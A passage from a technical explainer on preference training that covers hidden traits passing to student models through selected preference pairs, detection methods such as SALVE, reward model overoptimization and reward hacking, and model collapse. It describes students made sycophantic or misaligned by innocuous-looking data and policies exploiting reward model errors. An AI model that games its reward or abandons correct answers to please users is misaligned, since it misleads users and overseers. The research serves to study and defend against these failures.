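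$$w=\big[\log p(y_w\mid x,s)-\log p(y_l\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The developer keeps the pairs with the highest $w$ and trains a student on them with no system prompt. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers kept the top 10% of Tulu 2.5, a public data set, and removed examples directly related to the trait. A student trained on pairs selected for a love of elephants included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes" in its advice on personal budgeting. Pairs written entirely in English could make a student answer in another language.

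The method works by adding up weak effects. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student towards the trait by 0.02 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. About 51% of the pairs push towards the trait and 49% away, so nobody could detect the pattern in a handful of examples. But over 25,000 pairs, the average push adds up to 500 units, while the random variation adds up to only about 158.

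The theory behind it is that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately a product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response:

$$\log p(y\mid x,s)\approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

If so, $w$ measures how closely the difference between the two responses lines up with the change the system prompt causes. Training on many pairs with high $w$ moves the student in the direction the prompt would.

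Unlike the shared-weights explanation, this one doesn't require teacher and student to have the same starting weights. They only need similar $\psi$, meaning that they represent responses in similar ways. Hu and colleagues tested this by having OLMo-2-1B select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs under a prompt to always agree with the user, and another 25,000 under a prompt describing an AI that wants to harm people. They trained five students on each set: OLMo-2-1B itself, a newer OLMo model, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Rnj families. All five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than they were before training, and more than they did when trained on randomly selected pairs. The change showed in the students' answers, which rarely happened in Kim and Choi's experiment.

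The selected pairs may not be as unrelated to the trait as they look. For example, a prompt to flatter the user could favor a warm tone, and the team used only about the first 20 tokens of each response, where such a tone would show. The team also chose these subsets to have an effect. A developer who filters pairs with a prompted model does something similar, but normally asks the model about quality, and the experiments did not test ordinary filters.

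### What this means for ordinary preference data

Animal preferences passed most clearly through labels or scores when the judge was a copy of the student and researchers used its probabilities directly. Developers more often ask a different model for a written verdict on quality, as with GPT-4.1 for Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-120b for LLM-jp-4. A hidden trait in such a judge is probably a smaller problem than its visible biases, which are much stronger and can affect any student. The risk from a hidden trait is higher if a copy of the policy judges the policy's own answers. That judge would not need a prompt to pass on a trait, since 8 of Kim and Choi's 17 positive results came from fine-tuned judges.

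The best evidence from ordinary data suggests that these traits come from the models that wrote the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Half of its preference data was labeled without a judge, with responses from Qwen3-32B chosen and those from Qwen3-0.6B rejected. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed reduced it to 0.6%.

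The researchers also trained students on pairs from other combinations of models. The quantity $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses give in. In most of these tests, the student and the two models that wrote the responses came from different model families, so shared starting weights can't be the main explanation. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so part of the correlation could reflect other differences between large and small models.

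Here, the label always indicates which model wrote the response, so every pair trains the student to write like the same model. When GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models instead, sycophancy rose less than half as much. In a similar comparison for Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, the original GPT-judged data slightly reduced sycophancy, while responses from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Using a judge to choose among responses from many models therefore seems to reduce the problem, but a judge that consistently favored one sycophantic model could bring it back.

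### Looking for a hidden trait

A person who read the Olmo 3 pairs would probably not expect them to make a model sycophantic. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so the labels, taken at face value, would train the student to correct the user.

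Filtering didn't help much either. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranks training pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses matches the change in a model's activations during training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced a harmful behavior in OLMo 2 by 63%, but removing 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy in Olmo 3. Logit-Linear Selection found a subset of Tulu 2.5 that was much more sycophantic than a random one, but found no such subset of the Qwen pairs. The signal seems to be spread thinly across all the Qwen pairs.

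In September 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced a method called SALVE that looks at a whole data set instead of single examples. It searches for the system prompt that would make an untrained copy of the model most likely to produce the data:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them to fit the data, without changing the model's weights.
2. It asks the model to write out its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences.
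3. It samples many versions of each sentence, keeps the four prompts that fit the data best so far, and extends them with another sentence.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by teacher models that had been prompted to love an animal, and 18 named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier attempts, none of its 20 named the right animal. SALVE often identified the animal even from lists that had no effect on a student model, so a positive result doesn't mean that training on the lists will pass on the trait.

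The method also worked on preference pairs chosen by Logit-Linear Selection. For nearly every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which another model could usually guess the trait. It could almost never do so with prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs. But some of the text in the recovered prompts was invented. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise to compliment the user, followed by text about carbohydrates. For Qwen2.5-7B, one prompt only called for a friendly, playful tone, which may be part of what a model learns from the sycophancy data but would not alert a developer.

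In these tests, someone had put a trait into every data set. Ordinary preference data have many effects at once, and Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only the strongest. Developers can test for a suspected trait directly by training a model on the data and comparing its answers before and after. But a small trial could miss the trait, because Olmo 3 needed at least 75,000 of the Qwen pairs to become as sycophantic as it did after full DPO training.

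## Optimizing against a reward model trained on model-made labels

A reward model that is right most of the time can still produce a bad policy, because training for high scores leads the policy to responses that the reward model overrates. This overoptimization occurred in AlpacaFarm, where policies trained on human labels got worse while their reward model scores kept rising.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human raters to measure the effect of optimizing against a reward model. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization got stronger, people liked the summaries less, though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually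 its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The pattern persists in newer systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions and rewarded for meeting written criteria. For about 240 steps, the reward and a separate "gold" score rose together. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the reward climbed to 72%.

### A gold model in place of human raters

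Mapping such curves in detail takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as the chosen response. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimization.

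This setup was designed as a cheap simulation of RLHF with human labels, but it is also literally what developers do when they train a reward model on model-made labels, with the labelling model as the gold model.

The results fit two formulas. Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gain in gold score is then

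$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance before overoptimization reduces it, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Both depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of training data.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Choosing the best of 16 responses then raises the gold score by 0.90 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 responses, then falls to 0.90 with 3,000 and 0.75 with 22,000, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score can't hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

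Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A later theoretical paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), proves that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. Under those conditions, once the true reward has peaked, more optimization won't raise it again.

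Optimizing against larger proxies produced higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for proxies of every size, so the benefit came from a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably.

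Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Responses unlike the training data

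Random error in the proxy explains why a policy improves less than its score suggests. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 2 points above average in gold score. In general, the share of the proxy's advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the gold score}}{\text{variance of the gold score}+\text{variance of the error}}$$

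Such errors make the gain smaller but can't reverse it, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may give an extremely long answer an even higher score, even though the extra words no longer help.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less accurate a proxy is on unfamiliar responses. They classified a response as "supported" if every token was a plausible continuation given the reward model's training data, and as "unsupported" otherwise. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. As training continued,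 the policy produced more unsupported responses, so the proxy became less reliable.

One such error can ruin a training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed.

The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on held-out pairs, doesn't show how it will behave on unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The models in each set had nearly the same accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. They disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them.

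### Overoptimization in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO on a fixed data set also has this problem, even though it never scores new responses with a separate reward model. They trained summarization policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with seven strengths of KL constraint. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With weak constraints, policies often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse with further training.

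The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these curves well when win rate replaced the gold score. A quadratic function of $d$ fit about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

DPO can overoptimize because a finite set of pairs leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen answer C. If the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Giving A and B 50% each satisfies this, but so does giving them 1% each and C the other 98%. The labels don't rule out C even if it is nonsense. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

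Freezing model-made labels therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. The developer still needs to decide when to stop training, and the policy's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between this accuracy and win rate among policies of the same size.

### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of additional data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

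$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

When $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, moving the policy further would improve it, but adding labels wouldn't. When $\log M$ is smaller, more optimization won't help without more labels.

The proof starts from a simplified model. There is a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so it earns the average. Any trained policy then has a gain $\Delta$ of at most

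$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies however good the labels are. A standard inequality for KL divergence gives, for every positive number $t$,

$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ depends on how many responses the labels cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected reward stays average. A policy can do no better than choose the best of the roughly $2pM$ compared responses that are relevant to the prompt. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly with the number of draws, from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for a thousand draws to 4.86 for a million.

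Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If the labels cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, they give the full ranking of those responses, and the policy can pick the best relevant one. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large. The same law holds for noisy labels, although more labels may be needed.

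To test the law, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they selected among up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy achieved. A curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ fit these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while a straight line in $M$ explained only about half of the variation. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. The test also covered only selection and reweighting of existing responses, not policy training.

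Suppose a developer increases the number of labels from 3,000 to 300,000. Setting constants aside, the ceiling on the gain rises by about 25%:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 3{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.6}{8.0}}\approx 1.25$$

At Lambert's prices, the extra labels would cost less than $3,000 from a model and at least $297,000 from people. The percentage increase depends on the constants. If only a tenth of responses are relevant to a typical prompt, replacing $M$ by $pM$ makes it 34%. For any $p$, a hundred times as many labels raise the useful KL budget by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing among about a hundred times as many responses.

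### A proxy that does not mislead on average

The proof also describes a proxy that can't cause overoptimization on average. Let $T$ be the set of labels and $R_i$ the true reward of response $i$. The proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the labels:

$$\hat r_i=\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid T]$$

If a policy uses only the labels and the prompt to choose a response $J$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_J]=\mathbb{E}[\hat r_J]$$

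The policy has no information about the rewards beyond the labels, and the proxy already takes the labels into account. However hard the policy searches for high scores, its expected true reward equals its expected proxy score, so the expected true reward can't fall while the expected proxy score rises.

In the earlier example, half the variance in the proxy score was error, so a response that scored 4 points above average was worth only 2 points above average. This ideal proxy would give it that lower score. If the labels provided no information about a response, the proxy would give it an average score, so training would not push the policy toward it.

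Ordinary reward models don't lower scores that rest on little evidence. Bradley–Terry training finds one set of scores that fits the labels and extends it to unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared an ordinary model with two alternatives in best-of-n sampling. The responses the ordinary model selected had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores. A Bayesian alternative, which accounts for uncertainty, selected the responses with the highest gold scores.

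### What a gold model leaves out

Even the ideal proxy is only as good as the target behind the labels. Let $\hat r$ be the proxy's score for a response, $g$ the gold model's score and $h$ the score that people would give. The proxy's total error is

$$\hat r-h=(\hat r-g)+(g-h)$$

Studies with a gold model measure $\hat r-g$ and treat $g-h$ as zero. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between labels and human intent. More labels from the gold model can shrink $\hat r-g$ but do not affect $g-h$.

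If the gold model scores the ten-step list higher even though it recommends hot water for the jumper, a proxy fitted to enough of the gold model's labels will too. As the policy learns to write such lists, its gold score rises, so the experiment finds no overoptimization even though the hot water would still shrink the jumper.

The 25% increase from additional labels is likewise an increase in gold score. How much of it people would notice depends on how closely the gold model's scores correlate with human judgments. That correlation may be much lower on responses from a heavily optimized policy than on ordinary ones, just as the proxy's scores correlate less with the gold model's after heavy optimization.

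In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge relabelled other stories to train smaller judges, which then supplied preferences for online DPO. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered directly. The reported result may depend on the choice of gold judge.

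The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered directly trained policies with higher peak gold ratings. One checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce different policies.

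Raychev and colleagues don't conclude that people would prefer the same policies. The gold judge also answered directly and came from the same model family as the judges that seemed to work better, so it may share their preferences. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by direct-answer judges in 42 cases, too close to half to support a conclusion. The gold ratings also didn't reflect an obvious defect. In one setting where direct answers won, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

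### Tests with human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings as the target. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gradually gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. With $K$ as the KL divergence, they predicted the gain in human ratings as

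$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt K+BK, \qquad A=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The first term is therefore $\rho$ times the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit from Aouad and colleagues' proof. The coefficient $B$ measures how the curve starts to bend, and a negative value means the gains are slowing.

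Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries, the average gain at the strongest setting was 0.215 points on the raters' scale, and the prediction was off by an average of 0.017. Without the second term, the error was 0.031. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012.

These results support only the early part of the curve. Choi and colleagues tested the formula mainly up to a KL divergence of 0.10, while choosing the better of two responses gives 0.19. The human-rated experiments reweighted fixed texts instead of training a policy. In a separate DPO experiment, which used a second reward model as the target, the gain was about half the gain from ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence.

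*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had people and four language models compare a trained policy with its starting point. By majority vote of the human annotators, the trained policy won 50.7% of comparisons and lost 8.7%. Judged by each language model separately, it won 56.7–62.0% and lost fewer than 17%. People declared more ties than the models did, but they also clearly found that the policy had improved. The test was small, used non-experts and covered only one stage of training, so it can't show whether the policy had been better earlier in training.

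AlpacaFarm and the early work on summaries provide more direct human evidence of a decline, though with models that are small by current standards. None of these studies directly tested for a decline with model-made labels, which would require optimizing a policy against a proxy fitted to a labelling model and having people judge the policy at many stages.

### Ensembles and cautious rewards

A developer can reduce overoptimization by training several reward models and distrusting responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels with different random seeds. They tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

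$$r_{\text{cautious}}=\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)-\lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

Suppose three reward models give a response scores of 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3 and the variance is 2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the cautious score is $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, and the lowest score is 1. If a response exploits an error in only two of the models, a policy trained on either of these scores gains less from it than one trained on the average.

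Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold model, flipping 25% of its labels at random to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, both cautious methods eliminated overoptimization, while the plain average did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and that larger penalty held back the policy's improvement.

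Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from people and found a more limited benefit from ensembles. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

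Shared errors are likely to be a bigger problem when all the reward models learn from the same labelling model. If that model overrates tidy lists, three reward models might each give a bad list a score of 4. The variance is zero, so the cautious score is also 4, and the list beats the response that scored 4, 4 and 1. The test by Coste and colleagues couldn't reveal this because the gold model was right by definition and the added errors were random. Ensembles can detect uncertainty about what the labelling model would prefer, but they can't detect a preference that it applies consistently and people don't share.

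Ensembles are also expensive, especially if each member needs its own pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper versions, in which the reward models share most of their parameters or the developer averages their weights into a single model. Both approaches may reduce the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

Dai and colleagues instead penalize any response containing a token that the reward model's training data doesn't support. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as its responses resemble that data. The method reduced overoptimization in their tests, which again used a gold model as the target. But such responses can still exploit a bias in the labels, since a tidy list with bad advice may look just like the training data.

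Developers can also label samples from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes responses like the ones it has to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced overoptimization, as measured by a gold model, and that the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

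## Repeated training on data that a preference model selects or labels

Developers often repeat these methods, using the output of one round as training data for the next. In a selection loop, a model writes responses, a person or a preference model picks some of them, and the next version of the model trains on those. In a relabelling loop, the developer collects new preference labels on each new policy's responses, fits a new reward model to them, and trains the policy again. Selection changes what a model can still write after many rounds, and so does repeated training without selection.

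### Model collapse without selection

Suppose a data set has 100 answers about wine stains. Of these, 90 recommend detergent, 8 recommend vinegar and 2 recommend glycerine. A model learns these shares exactly and writes 100 new answers, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new answers mentions glycerine is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

If that happens, no later model can recommend glycerine, because none of the answers in its training data do. If glycerine remains, there is a similar risk of it disappearing in the next round, and the chance that it eventually disappears is 98%. In the end, all the answers recommend the same thing, and there is a 90% chance that it is detergent.

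*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses this kind of argument to explain model collapse, the loss of variety or quality when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In early collapse, rare content disappears. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The wine example has only sampling error, but real models also lose information because they can't represent the data perfectly and because training is imperfect.

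Complete collapse takes a long time when there is a lot of data. With two equally common answers, it takes about 140 rounds on average if each round has 100 examples, and about 1.4 million rounds if each has a million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse. Rare content can disappear much sooner. An answer with one example in the data has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round, whether the data set has 100 examples or a million.

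Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles and wrote some text that the first model would almost never have written. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

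### Replacing data and accumulating it

In these examples, each new data set replaces the last. A developer could instead add the new data to everything collected so far. To see the difference, suppose that a model learns only the average length of an answer, and that lengths have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each round produces $n$ new answers. After $t$ rounds, the expected squared error in the average is

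$$\text{replacing:}\;\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating:}\;\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With replacement, every round adds the full sampling error of a new batch. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of the data in round $t$, so its sampling error moves the average only $1/t$ as far. If the standard deviation is 60 words and each round has 100 answers, the first model's average is typically off by 6 words. After 100 rounds of replacement, the error is about 60 words. With accumulation it never gets above 7.7 words, even though real answers make up only 1% of the data by round 100.

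*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contrast for real generative models and proves that the error stays bounded in a chain of linear models. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* finds the same contrast in three other settings, including the fine-tuning of language models.

### Why the dispute continues

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had not collapsed, because the error had levelled off.

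Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on what the error is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, accumulation leads to collapse in the example about answer lengths. After 100 rounds the developer has 10,000 answers. If people had written them all, the average would typically be off by 0.6 words instead of 7.7. Accumulation stops the error from growing, but the later answers barely reduce it.

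This helps to reconcile the accumulation results with those of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that in a regression problem, making as little as 1% of the training data synthetic could stop larger training sets from improving the model. A constant share of flawed data leaves an error that adding more data in the same proportions can't remove.

Averages over many runs raise a similar problem. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a bell curve is refitted each round to a fixed number of samples from the last one, its variance shrinks to zero, yet its expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this growth to the drifting mean. But in a single run, the mean almost certainly stops drifting as the variance shrinks, so the growing average comes from a few runs in which the variance became very large.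 *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are little help to developers, who usually train a large model only once.

Recent theory has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also proves that without some of these assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast, even if the original data stay in the training set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) gives a sharp criterion for bell-curve models. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) holds that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

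Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic collapse is unlikely but expect models to lose some rare content. Their review isn't independent of the accumulation results, since Schaeffer worked on both. Their main objection to the early experiments is that developers don't discard existing internet data after training a model. This objection is good for pretraining but weaker for preference training, where a developer can easily train each new policy on the latest batch alone.

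### How selection changes the loop

The loops so far train on everything the model writes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze what happens when someone picks the training examples. The model $p_t$ writes $K$ responses, and the selector chooses one of them by an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

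$$\text{probability of choosing } x_k \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

The next model trains on the chosen responses. On average, response $x$ appears in the pool $K\,p_t(x)$ times. Each copy wins with a probability of $e^{r(x)}$ divided by the pool's total, which for a large pool is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$. The $K$s cancel, so if the next model reproduces the chosen responses exactly,

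$$p_{t+1}(x)\;=\;p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round therefore multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The denominator is the same for every response, so each round multiplies the odds between two responses by the ratio of their $e^{r}$ values.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write either of two answers, and that ratio is 1.2. The selector would prefer the higher-scoring answer in only about 55% of direct comparisons. After 10 rounds, the odds of the model writing the higher-scoring answer are $1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$, so it writes that answer 86% of the time. After 20 rounds, the odds are about 38, and it writes that answer 97% of the time.

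Over $t$ rounds, the factors multiply to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. This gives the target policy of RLHF with $\tau=1/t$, so 50 rounds of selection correspond to $\tau=0.02$, the value AlpacaFarm used for PPO on human labels. The model reaches this policy with no reward scores or rejected responses in its training data.

The update also shows how fast the reward rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

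The last term can't be negative, so the average never falls. The term is large only while the model still writes responses with different rewards, and each gain reduces that variety. In the example, $e^r$ is 1.2 for one answer and 1 for the other. The average of $e^r$ rises from 1.10 to 1.109 in the first round and approaches 1.2 more and more slowly.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for pools of any size. Smaller pools slow the process. If the selector chooses between only two responses at a time, the favored answer takes about 20 rounds instead of 10 to reach 86%.

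They also prove that the loop converges if rewards are bounded, each new model fits its data exactly, and the first model gives some probability to responses with the highest reward. In the limit, only those responses remain, in their original proportions, so variety can survive only among responses tied for the highest reward. With a finite sample, though, some of these would disappear by chance, as glycerine did.

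### The selector's mistakes

The reward that rises is the selector's. Suppose a response's reward is its true value $v$ plus an error $e$ that stays the same from round to round. After $t$ rounds, the odds between two responses have changed by

$$e^{\,t\,(v_1-v_2)}\times e^{\,t\,(e_1-e_2)}$$

The loop compounds differences in error exactly as it compounds differences in value. Suppose the list that would shrink the jumper is worth 0.10 less than the short answer, but a reward model overrates it by 0.28. The model then scores the list 0.18 higher, so each round multiplies the ratio of lists to short answers by about 1.2. If the two answers start out equally common, the list makes up 97% of answers after 20 rounds.

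Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with a small image generator. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 images, and an image classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep. When the score was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost only airplanes. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever of ten categories it thought most likely. The classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and the mix of categories became steadily more uneven, although the score was not supposed to favor any of them.

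### What retained real data does

Keeping real data in the training set limits both effects. In the example with two answers, suppose that half the training data in every round comes from the original set, where the answers are equally common. The favored answer's share then settles at 54% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth of the data is original, it settles at 77%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward still ends up higher than in the original data. They also bound the KL divergence from those data if original examples make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the training set. This threshold is half for pools of two but almost 94% for pools of 16. As the two-answer example suggests, a smaller share can still help a lot. In their image experiment with the confidence score, when two thirds of the data were real, the ten categories stayed about equally common and the reward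 rose and then leveled off.

The retained examples can come from the first model instead of from people, and they will also keep the loop near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. But they don't correct the selector, and at 54% the worse answer is still slightly more common than at the start.

### Selectors who want different things

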